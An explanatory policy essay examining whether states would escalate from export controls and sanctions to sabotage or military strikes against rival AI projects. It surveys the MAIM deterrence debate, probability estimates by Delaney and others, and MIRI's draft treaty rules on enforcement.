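# Do high AI stakes push enforcement past sanctions toward sabotage or preventive force?

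## Sanctions, sabotage and preventive force: the basic terms

A state that cannot persuade a rival to give up a dangerous or treaty-breaking artificial intelligence (AI) project can apply economic pressure, sabotage the project or attack it with military force. Strategists disagree about what governments would do if they believed advanced AI could permanently settle the balance of power. Some expect governments to go past sanctions to sabotage or bombing. Others expect economic pressure to remain the main tool, because attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be too dangerous and achieve too little.

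Suppose intelligence officers tell a head of government that a rival state is about a year away from artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival has already reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. The officers think, but aren't sure, that ASI would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state or group of states could resist it. The government already restricts sales of advanced chips to the rival. It can tighten those export controls and press its allies to do the same. It can order its hackers to corrupt the rival's training runs and hope that nobody traces the damage. It can fire missiles at the data centers. It can also wait for better intelligence, but that would leave less time to act before the rival reaches ASI.

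As of December 2026, no binding international agreement on AI provides for enforcement against a state that breaks it. A government enforcing a limit on a rival would act on its own judgment, perhaps with allies, and the rival might well never have accepted that limit.

### Three kinds of pressure

The sender is the state that applies pressure, and the target is the state it pressures. Economic coercion means sanctions, export controls and other ways of denying the target trade, finance or technology. Sabotage means deliberately disrupting a project, covertly or openly, through cyberattacks, insiders or physical damage short of a military strike. Preventive force means a military attack meant to stop a threat before it matures.

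| | Economic coercion | Sabotage | Preventive force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Changes the target's incentives; a cut in chip supply also slows the work | Slows the project | Destroys the project's means |
| Visibility | Open, usually announced | Often hidden or deniable | Obvious to everyone |
| Speed | Months to years | Fast once the sender has access, which may take long to gain | Hours or days once ordered |
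| Likely reply | Counter-sanctions, smuggling, home-grown substitutes | Tighter security, sabotage in return | Military retaliation, with a risk of nuclear escalation |

The borders between the columns are not sharp, and writers draw them in different places. Karl Mueller of RAND wrote a chapter on attacks against AI projects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He uses "preventive attack" for everything from missile strikes to assassinations and subtle cyberattacks. The possible targets he lists include laboratories, chip foundries, data centers, power plants, transmission lines, the models themselves, and people, from researchers to investors. Preventive force in the narrower sense covers only military attacks. The distinction matters because a government might accept the risks of a cyberattack but not those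 of a missile strike.

Mueller thinks that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that a smaller attack might never be traced to the attacker. However, an attack small enough to hide may do less damage.

AI projects seem vulnerable to both economic and physical pressure because they depend on compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the states that host those companies can cut off supply. The largest data centers are visible from space and use enormous amounts of power. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025). He records the argument that compute is currently very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage or destroy, and the reply that developers could move into hardened underground sites or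 spread training over many places. Mueller thinks the American AI sector is already so large and varied that an attacker would struggle to cripple it.

### Prevention and preemption, denial and punishment

Preventive and preemptive attacks differ in how close the danger is. A state that preempts believes that its enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the standard example. A state that attacks preventively does not expect an imminent strike but would rather fight now than later, usually because it expects the balance of military power to shift against it. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, was preventive. Truly preemptive attacks count as self-defense under international law, but preventive ones usually do not.

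Governments have a motive to blur preemption and prevention. According to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, officials and many analysts confuse preemption, which is not controversial, with prevention, which is. A strike on a rival's AI project would almost always be preventive, since training a model is not an armed attack and the rival may not plan one. A government that expected a rival to build ASI within weeks would probably still call its strike preemptive, arguing that it could not defend itself once the rival had ASI. The legal tradition that RAND describes gives that argument little support, because it bases the right to strike first on an expected attack, not on an expected loss of power.

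Denial and punishment are two ways to deter an adversary, that is, to convince it not to act. Deterrence by denial convinces the adversary that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens so much harm that even success would not be worth having (McCallion 2025, *Grand Strategy*, an explainer from the think tank Defense Priorities). *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives arming an ally to resist an invasion as an example of denial, and threatening the would-be invader with economic sanctions as an example of punishment. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. It discusses mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposed condition in which rivals' threats of sabotage deter any state's bid for AI dominance.

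Economic and physical tools can each be used for punishment or denial. Freezing a target's foreign assets is punishment, but banning the sale of advanced chips to it is denial, because the ban makes the project less likely to succeed even if the target is willing to accept the harm. Sabotaging a training run is also denial, while threatening power grids or ports that have nothing to do with AI is punishment. MIRI expects pressure to move from denial toward punishment. Strategists often regard denial as steadier and less escalatory, but it deters only if it comes close to guaranteeing failure, and MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay an AI project. A sender that finds delay insufficient would have to threaten wider harm.

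### The escalation hypothesis

The claim that high stakes push governments past sanctions is a chain of four beliefs, all of which the same leaders must hold at the same time:

1. The stakes are decisive.
2. Sanctions are too weak or too slow.
3. An attack, covert or military, would work better.
4. The likely retaliation is acceptable.

Stakes here are what a state believes it would lose if a rival's AI project succeeded or escaped control. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations of AGI matter more for stability than how near or powerful it really is. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, predicts that powerful states would see a rival's sole possession of ASI as an imminent threat to their existence, and that Russia, for one, would not be reassured by American promises to use it peacefully. Delaney is a little less certain, estimating a chance of about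 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had ASI. His doubt comes partly from the fact that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

One complaint about sanctions is that they are too weak. Deterrence requires a threatened loss greater than the expected gain, and it is hard to think of an asset freeze that would outweigh permanent dominance. Another is that they are too slow. Dan Hendrycks, one of the strategists who proposed MAIM, expects an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors, to take months. A chip embargo imposed at that point would leave the target with all the chips it had already bought. Neither complaint is conclusive, since a state that began restricting chips years earlier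 would have slowed the project before it became urgent. Writers on sabotage tend to assume that high stakes make sanctions inadequate more than they argue for it; Delaney's review mentions sanctions only in a note, as one of several other ways to apply pressure.

To prefer an attack to sanctions, leaders need only think that it would delay the project longer, even if it would not end it. That longer delay is uncertain, however. MIRI points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. But Mueller observes that poor odds of success do little to discourage an attacker who risks almost nothing by trying, which is a reason to expect cyberattacks but not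 bombing.

Sabotage and bombing differ most in the retaliation they risk. Delaney expects Chinese leaders to fear a fierce response to any physical strike on American soil. Mueller thinks wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how much harm they would do, while limited or deniable attacks will look safer than they are. He also notes that Japan's leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because the alternative seemed worse to them. Leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might reason the same way.

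A chain of events like this is less likely than any single step in it. Delaney's version has three steps: China expects disempowerment (70 percent), China then takes actions that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States backs down (60 percent). He multiplies these to get about 25 percent. The last step doesn't affect whether a state would attack at all, so the chance of an attack is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. These figures are one analyst's guesses. The second step includes cyberattacks as well as missile strikes, so the implied chance of military force is lower than 42 percent.

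### The rival hypothesis

People can think AI is important enough to badly frighten leaders and still expect economic coercion to remain the main tool. They predict that frightened leaders will impose harsher export controls, recruit more allies to enforce them and spend more on their own AI.

Much of their case rests on nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He doubts that it would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense. If he is right, a state that bombed a nuclear-armed rival would still be exposed to retaliation. It would also have less reason to attack, since a rival that won the AI race could not conquer a nuclear-armed loser and would have only limited leverage over it. The argument's weakness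 is that leaders who do not share Fearon's confidence in their arsenal could still panic.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND author, argues that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress is unlikely ever to be good enough to justify a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. Export controls do not require such precise intelligence, because a government can impose them early on a suspicion, tighten them gradually and lift them if the suspicion proves wrong.

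A state that is behind can also copy the leader. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it can and then use the technology more effectively. In that case, an attack on American laboratories would destroy the research that China hoped to exploit.

The leading state may have a stronger motive to attack than its rivals. Burdette and Demelash, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but consider an attack more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They consider the risk highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, in a passage quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI. The United States currently leads and also has the most power to restrict the supply of advanced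 chips, so the state with the most to gain from an attack would also have the best economic alternative to one.

The visible record up to early 2025 fits this view. In April 2025, MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage against AI projects. But the record fits the escalation hypothesis almost as well if leaders did not yet believe the stakes were decisive. Distinguishing between the two requires cases in which leaders did believe the stakes were decisive, and the best-documented of these involve nuclear weapons.

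### Using the tools together

A government can combine sanctions, sabotage and preventive force. It can keep export controls in place while its hackers sabotage the target's data centers, and hold bombers in reserve. Strategists often call an ordering of responses from mild to severe an escalation ladder. MIRI gives two reasons to escalate step by step: the target gets a chance to back down, and the government, which does not know in advance what will work, learns whether harsher measures are necessary. But early steps can also undermine later ones, because a target that discovers sabotage has good reason to bury or scatter its data centers, which would make them harder to bomb.

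The two hypotheses can therefore both be partly right. A government that adds a covert cyberattack to an embargo has escalated, even if the embargo still does most of the damage. Because governments publish their sanctions but hide their sabotage, a public record that contains only sanctions does not prove that they used nothing else.

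## The case that states will sabotage rival AI projects

The best-known argument that governments will go past sanctions is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack on the other without suffering a devastating one in return.

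### Why rivals would not wait

Suppose one state is racing toward superintelligence and nobody else is close. If its engineers keep control of the AI, the state can use it to design weapons and defenses that others can't match, and might even find a way around their nuclear arsenals. If the engineers lose control, the AI could harm every country. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the survival of the other great powers is at risk in both cases. Those powers can't safely wait to see which happens, because a state with superintelligence could probably stop any later attack. They will therefore disable the project before it finishes. The leading state can foresee this, so it should hesitate to race.

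This argument relies heavily on the risk of losing control of AI, because even a government that trusted the leading state completely would still have reason to fear an accident. In their September 2025 defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, expect even allies to be gravely concerned if a state begins an intelligence recursion. Promises of peaceful use would not calm that fear. But a government that regards runaway AI as science fiction fears only domination, which it can hope to avoid by catching up.

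States also need the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the projects' reliance on huge data centers and a few chip makers, and to lax security at most AI companies. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but a company that diverts time and effort to security risks losing the race to one that doesn't, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI projects to stay vulnerable in the near term.

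The size of the lead matters more than when anyone reaches ASI. As Delaney notes, China would have little to fear from an American ASI if its own systems were always nearly as good. The argument for sabotage therefore depends on the lead growing quickly. The mechanism usually proposed is an intelligence recursion, in which a head start of a few months could turn into an enormous difference in capability.

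### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the ways a state could disable a rival's AI project from mild to severe. Espionage comes first, because a state must know how far a project has progressed before deciding how to respond. The next step is covert sabotage by hackers or insiders, which disrupts the project without showing that anyone is to blame. If that achieves too little, the state can launch cyberattacks that the target is bound to notice. Physical strikes on data centers come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The most severe step is wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI.

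The ladder does not include economic coercion, and not every step on it requires states to believe that the stakes are decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that spying on a rival's AI projects and preparing cyberattacks on its data centers are routine work for intelligence agencies and military hackers, even when little is at stake. It is therefore safe to predict that states will sabotage each other's AI with minor cyberattacks, but bold to predict that they will use missiles.

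Delaney expects attacks to be much less likely the more severe they are. He adds that China may be especially reluctant to fire conventional missiles at the United States, because American commanders might mistake them for nuclear ones. Rival states already routinely carry out cyberattacks on each other, but a strike on another country's civilian AI projects would go far beyond what governments now consider acceptable.

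### What export controls are for

MAIM is the part of Hendrycks and colleagues' three-part strategy meant to restrain other great powers. Another part, nonproliferation, aims to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Export controls mainly serve this purpose. They also have a smaller role in the remaining part, competitiveness, which concerns a country's own strength, where they are listed among the ways to build economic strength.

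Dividing the tools this way makes some sense. A terrorist group has no giant data center to sabotage and may not care about threats, so the best hope is to keep it from getting chips. A great power already has a lot of chips and can make or smuggle more. However, because Hendrycks and colleagues rely on sabotage against great powers from the start, they never have to show that an embargo would fail against one.

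Some of the evidence for sabotage is also evidence for economic coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja believe a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If so, a ban on chip sales might achieve much of what they want from sabotage, provided it came early enough and the states that host the chip industry took part. This option is mainly available to the United States, because China has much less power to deprive American developers of chips by refusing to sell to them, and Russia has even less. The argument for sabotage therefore applies best to a state that is behind in AI and has no strong economic alternative.

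### Prediction and recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains both a forecast and a plan, which critics have found hard to tell apart. It forecasts that great powers will threaten sabotage, and carry it out if necessary, whether or not anyone advises them to. The TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* sets out the same idea and predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility.

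The plan is to make this standoff less dangerous. Governments would discuss which kinds of project might provoke an attack, build data centers away from cities to reduce deaths in an attack, and work toward inspections. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. The plan is meant to be acted on, however. Varun Krovi, who runs the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, described the paper as "a call to action" in the CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

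Evidence against the plan may not weaken the forecast of sabotage. If governments refuse inspections and bury their data centers, the plan has failed, but they may be even more likely to attack each other. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this from a secretive and heavily protected race. If the plan works well, states will make threats but seldom carry them out, so an absence of attacks would not refute the plan.

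The forecast also depends partly on whether states follow the plan. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper confuses the forecast with the plan, and a defender who replied in the comments agreed that it could have been clearer. The defender argued that AI projects are vulnerable today because they need vast amounts of compute in one place, and that states should work to keep them vulnerable as the technology changes. If developers learn to train advanced models on scattered or well-hidden hardware, sabotage will become harder. The forecast could then hold for a few years and fail later, unless governments had deliberately left their projects exposed.

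### Delaney's 25 percent

Delaney's 25 percent comes from multiplying a 0.7 chance that China expects disempowerment, a 0.6 chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 0.6 chance that the United States then backs down. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power.

Delaney puts the chance of an attack no higher than 60 percent because he finds the strategic logic strong but thinks leaders and institutions might struggle to act on it. A war over Taiwan would make attacks on American soil seem less outlandish. He sees reasons for the United States to back down, since its public cares much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own AI too. But American hawks might see a settlement as surrender, and officials might think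 China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

He describes the 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But his definition of a Chinese attack already includes a delay that long, so by that definition the chance is 42 percent, his figure for the first two steps alone. The 25 percent also leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM hope for, in which China's threats alone persuade the United States to slow down.

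Delaney says he treats the three premises as largely independent, but multiplying their probabilities doesn't require independence if each estimate is conditional on the earlier premises, as his are. The risk is that someone estimating a conditional probability will give an unconditional one by mistake, and here the two could be quite different. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

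An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down after an attack, and that Chinese leaders can tell whether it would. They attack with a probability of 80 percent if it would back down and 30 percent if it wouldn't. The overall chance of an attack is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as Delaney's figure. But the United States now backs down after 80 percent of attacks (0.48 ÷ 0.6), so the final result rises from 25 percent to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 percent.

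If American leaders expected China to attack and expected to give in afterwards, their best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. An attack would then be less likely, and MAIM would have worked as a deterrent.

Delaney's 42 percent is also limited to attacks that cause a long delay in cases where China fears disempowerment. It excludes failed attempts to stop American AI projects, and any tampering Chinese hackers might do for much more ordinary reasons.

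### Red lines

Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns whether the threat of sabotage could restrain anyone. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line. The state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The target must believe that the state is both able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the expected gain, and the target must be responsive to harms and gains.

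AI progress comes in small steps, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could approach ASI gradually, with no single step big enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested an intelligence recursion as the red line. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react, since AI systems that do acceptable work such as writing software could soon turn to designing their successors. An earlier line is also hard to draw because AI models tend to improve at many things at once, their developers can't reliably predict what the next one will be able to do, and a finished model can gain abilities when someone gives it better tools.

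A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is difficult because spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on new algorithms and designs, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Arnold also worries that progress may be too fast to follow, that it will be spread across many laboratories, and that spying will raise tensions, because a spy who can check on a rival's progress can also steal its work.

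Analysts could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it is too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that contain words like "reasonable". Governments can make their red lines clearer over time through talks, and can use minor sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. As for speed, David Abecassis, another critic,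 thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months to years.

The power grid example addresses vagueness but not visibility. Everyone notices a blackout, and the only doubt is about the response, but an AI company might automate its research for months before any outsider was sure of it. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and other forms of transparency to solve this problem, and they think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept them. MIRI considers this reasoning circular because the threat is supposed to win the inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry it out. The only way out MIRI sees is to threaten things not clearly connected to dangerous AI, which the target would probably resist as blackmail.

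MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute. Other states can observe these activities more easily. Export controls are also most effective at these points, so a government could defend such a line with economic pressure before it considered sabotage. But the world would give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI.

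Poor visibility into rival AI projects weakens MAIM as a plan for stability more than it weakens the prediction that states will sabotage each other. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in a passage that Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the danger, but reply that it comes from the race to ASI, not from MAIM, and that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. If they are right, sabotage is more likely, even though MAIM looks less reliable as a source of stability.

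### Delay and the cost of defiance

Even a state that sees a rival's project clearly may be unable to stop it. MIRI expects sabotage to do little more than cause delays. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined state could rebuild its data centers or move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is meant only to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while states work out a more stable arrangement that they can verify. In the meantime, a state that insists on racing has to put resources into protecting itself, and one that refuses all talks shows its rivals what it intends.

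The value of a delay depends on how far ahead the target is. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month setback to American developers alone would have wiped out that lead. If the United States had responded by slowing Chinese developers by six months too, it would have kept its lead. Sabotage can also do harm beyond delay. Delaney suggests that China might corrupt American AI systems, or just claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to trust them with military work.

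Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI program if it gives in to the threat, and also if it defies the threat and is attacked. Since it loses about as much either way, and defiance might succeed, it may as well continue the program.

Some simple algebra shows how strong this objection is. Let V be the value to the target of completing the project, compared with giving it up, and let p be the chance that sabotage stops it. If an attack costs the target nothing except the project, then carrying on is worth (1 − p)V, leaving aside the money spent along the way. That is better than giving up unless sabotage is certain to work. Now suppose that a successful attack also imposes some further cost, c. Carrying on is worth (1 − p)V − pc, so the threat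 deters only if

c > V(1 − p)/p

The further cost has to exceed one ninth of V if sabotage works nine times out of ten, and all of V if it works half the time. Either figure is enormous for leaders who believe the prize is permanent dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by aiming the threat at especially risky methods. A state that avoided an intelligence recursion could keep the rest of its AI industry, while one that went ahead might lose data centers that its businesses also use. States would then lose less by complying, and more by defying the threat, than the RAND researchers assume. But this works only if rivals can distinguish a recursion from ordinary AI development, which MIRI and Arnold doubt.

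The timing of an attack is another difficulty. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that a state could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence before it was attacked. A threat to attack late in the process may therefore encourage the target to hurry.

### Foresight, attribution and counter-threats

Leaders would order an attack only if they knew that a rival was about to dominate them and were willing to risk a war over it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either condition would be met. Training AI models is a normal commercial activity, while firing missiles at data centers is far outside what governments consider legitimate. Leaders would have to be very confident about the effects of a technology that doesn't yet exist before they saw such an attack as legitimate.

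Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. They expect attitudes to change as more officials come to agree, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the sabotage threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that a state that pursues total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals would be defending themselves.

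However, leaders decide whether to attack, and many of the people who advise China's leaders seem to disagree with these analysts. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in early 2026, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They think the competition is gradual and that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Leaders who believe this have no good reason to bomb American laboratories, though they have many reasons to spy on them.

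Attribution is also disputed. Under MAD, each side had to know who had attacked it so that it could strike back at the right country. Wildeford and Delaney think that advanced AI will make attackers much harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this doesn't matter, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. A state that expects its project to be ruined has less reason to start, whoever the saboteur turns out to be. The expectation of sabotage can deter a state in this way, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, minor attacks to serve as warnings. A state that thinks its training run failed by accident has received no warning, so a saboteur who wants to send one can't keep the attack hidden.

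States can also deter sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague red lines can work. If it has deterred attacks on the American power grid, it might also deter attacks on American data centers, at least when the attack would be large and easy to trace.

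### The same stakes on both sides

A state that believes AI will be decisive has a motive to sabotage a rival's project, but the rival may believe the same thing. MIRI points out that a state has an extraordinarily strong reason to continue if it sees superintelligence as its only route to lasting security, or fears that a rival will get there first. Delaying such a state's project is unlikely to make it stop, so MIRI expects states to threaten punishment as well as denial. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan (2025) of Columbia University similarly suspects that no threat may be enough to deter the development of superintelligence if states generally agree that it would bring an enormous strategic advantage. She is more hopeful about deterring particular military uses of AI.

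MIRI acknowledges that risk-averse leaders in the target state might still give up a project that will probably end in sabotage or war, even if the potential gain seems to justify the risk. Uncertainty about the technology could make them more cautious, or it could lead them to assume the worst and rush ahead.

To illustrate the effect of higher stakes, we can start with Delaney's estimates and invent new ones for a case in which leaders in both countries are more convinced that ASI would settle the balance of power. The chance that China expects disempowerment might rise from 70 to 90 percent, and the chance that it then carries out a damaging attack from 60 to 80 percent. But American leaders would also have more to lose by backing down, so the chance of that might fall from 60 to 30 percent.

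| | Delaney's estimates | Higher stakes (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging attack | 42% | 72% |
| Attack, and the United States backs down | 25% | 22% |
| Attack, and the United States does not back down | 17% | 50% |

The fall in the middle row depends on how stubborn the United States becomes. But the chance of an attack that fails to make American leaders back down, shown in the bottom row, would rise from 17 to 29 percent even if they remained as willing to back down as before.

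After such a failure, the attacker has to accept the rival's project or try something more violent. Its choice will depend partly on whether it can still compete. China can hope to copy or overtake American AI, while Russia, with its weak AI industry, is less able to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

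## Other strategies: sanctions first, strikes in reserve, or no attacks

MAIM relies on sabotage from the start. Most other published strategies use force only after economic pressure has failed, or not at all. Beliefs about the stakes explain only part of this difference, because the people most afraid of superintelligence have also written the most detailed plan for trying sanctions first.

### From airstrikes to a draft treaty

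In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no end date and no exception for governments or armies. States would track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster in an airstrike. He did not mention sanctions. Yudkowsky thought states should fear a war less than a violation of the halt, and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. He expected superhuman AI, built under anything like current conditions, to kill everyone, so by his reckoning even a nuclear war would be a smaller disaster.

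MIRI's later proposals still include the airstrike, but other measures come first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete agreement led by the United States and China. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same articles on enforcement but a different governing council.

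Scher and colleagues fear above all that nobody will be able to control ASI, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. On this view, an American project is as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one, so both governments have an interest in stopping everybody, themselves included. A partial halt would not last. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

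The agreement limits the number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover even runs the size of the one behind DeepSeek's R1, which was released in early 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

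### The order of enforcement

Members first pressure states that refuse to join with export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. If a state gets chips anyway, or if members find someone working toward ASI, the members turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions. They can then escalate to other ways of disrupting the work.

A member under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The accuser can then ask for a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspect site), and the host country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision. If the agreement's Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

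Protective actions under the draft agreement include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A government may take them if it has credible evidence that a state, or anyone else, is working toward ASI in violation of the agreement or is about to. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The government must try other measures first, except in emergencies or when time is short. The draft suggests economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. However, it sets no minimum time for these to work, so a government could decide within days that sanctions had failed.

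MIRI's draft puts cyberattacks and airstrikes in the same category, and both normally come after sanctions. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, put covert hacking near the bottom of their escalation ladder. A government that followed MIRI's draft would have to give up some of the minor sabotage that MAIM's defenders regard as routine, at least until it had tried economic pressure.

The draft also requires a government to announce the purpose of a protective action, its targets, and the conditions on which it will stop, either at the outset or as soon as security permits. The government must limit harm to civilians where practical, may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing another government, and must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat has gone. A long campaign of secret sabotage would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The target's leaders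 would know from the announcement what they had to do to end the attack.

In return, the other members promise not to treat a properly limited action as aggression or retaliate against it. A nuclear-armed state would be unlikely to keep that promise while missiles were hitting its data centers.

 A state outside the agreement has promised nothing at all, and a member under attack would probably argue that the action broke the rules.

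The draft bases protective actions on the UN Charter's right of self-defense and describes them as potentially "pre-emptive". Most would be preventive by the usual definitions, but members, unlike non-members, would at least have accepted the broader reading of self-defense in advance.

Arms control agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly to deter leaders who wrongly believe that ASI would benefit them, and because written rules may prevent abuse. They expect leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use limited military force in any case.

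### The United States and China as targets

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would also run its own verification effort and could take protective action without the Council's permission, because the Council reviews such actions afterwards. If China became convinced that the United States was cheating, it could decide on its own to impose sanctions and then attack. The two countries would be back in something close to MAIM, though with far more information about each other's chips.

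*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* removes the veto. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. The council approves inspections by majority vote, so the United States could be outvoted. American leaders could still refuse to let inspectors into a secret laboratory, but the refusal would be public, and other countries would find it easier to justify sanctions.

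Scher and colleagues are more confident about third countries. They think a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work. This is plausible, since a state that neither country would sell chips to would have few other suppliers. Sanctions would be much weaker against the United States or China, because China makes chips of its own and the United States has allies at nearly every stage of the supply chain. Trying sanctions first is therefore most believable as a plan for third countries, which are the least likely to build ASI soon.

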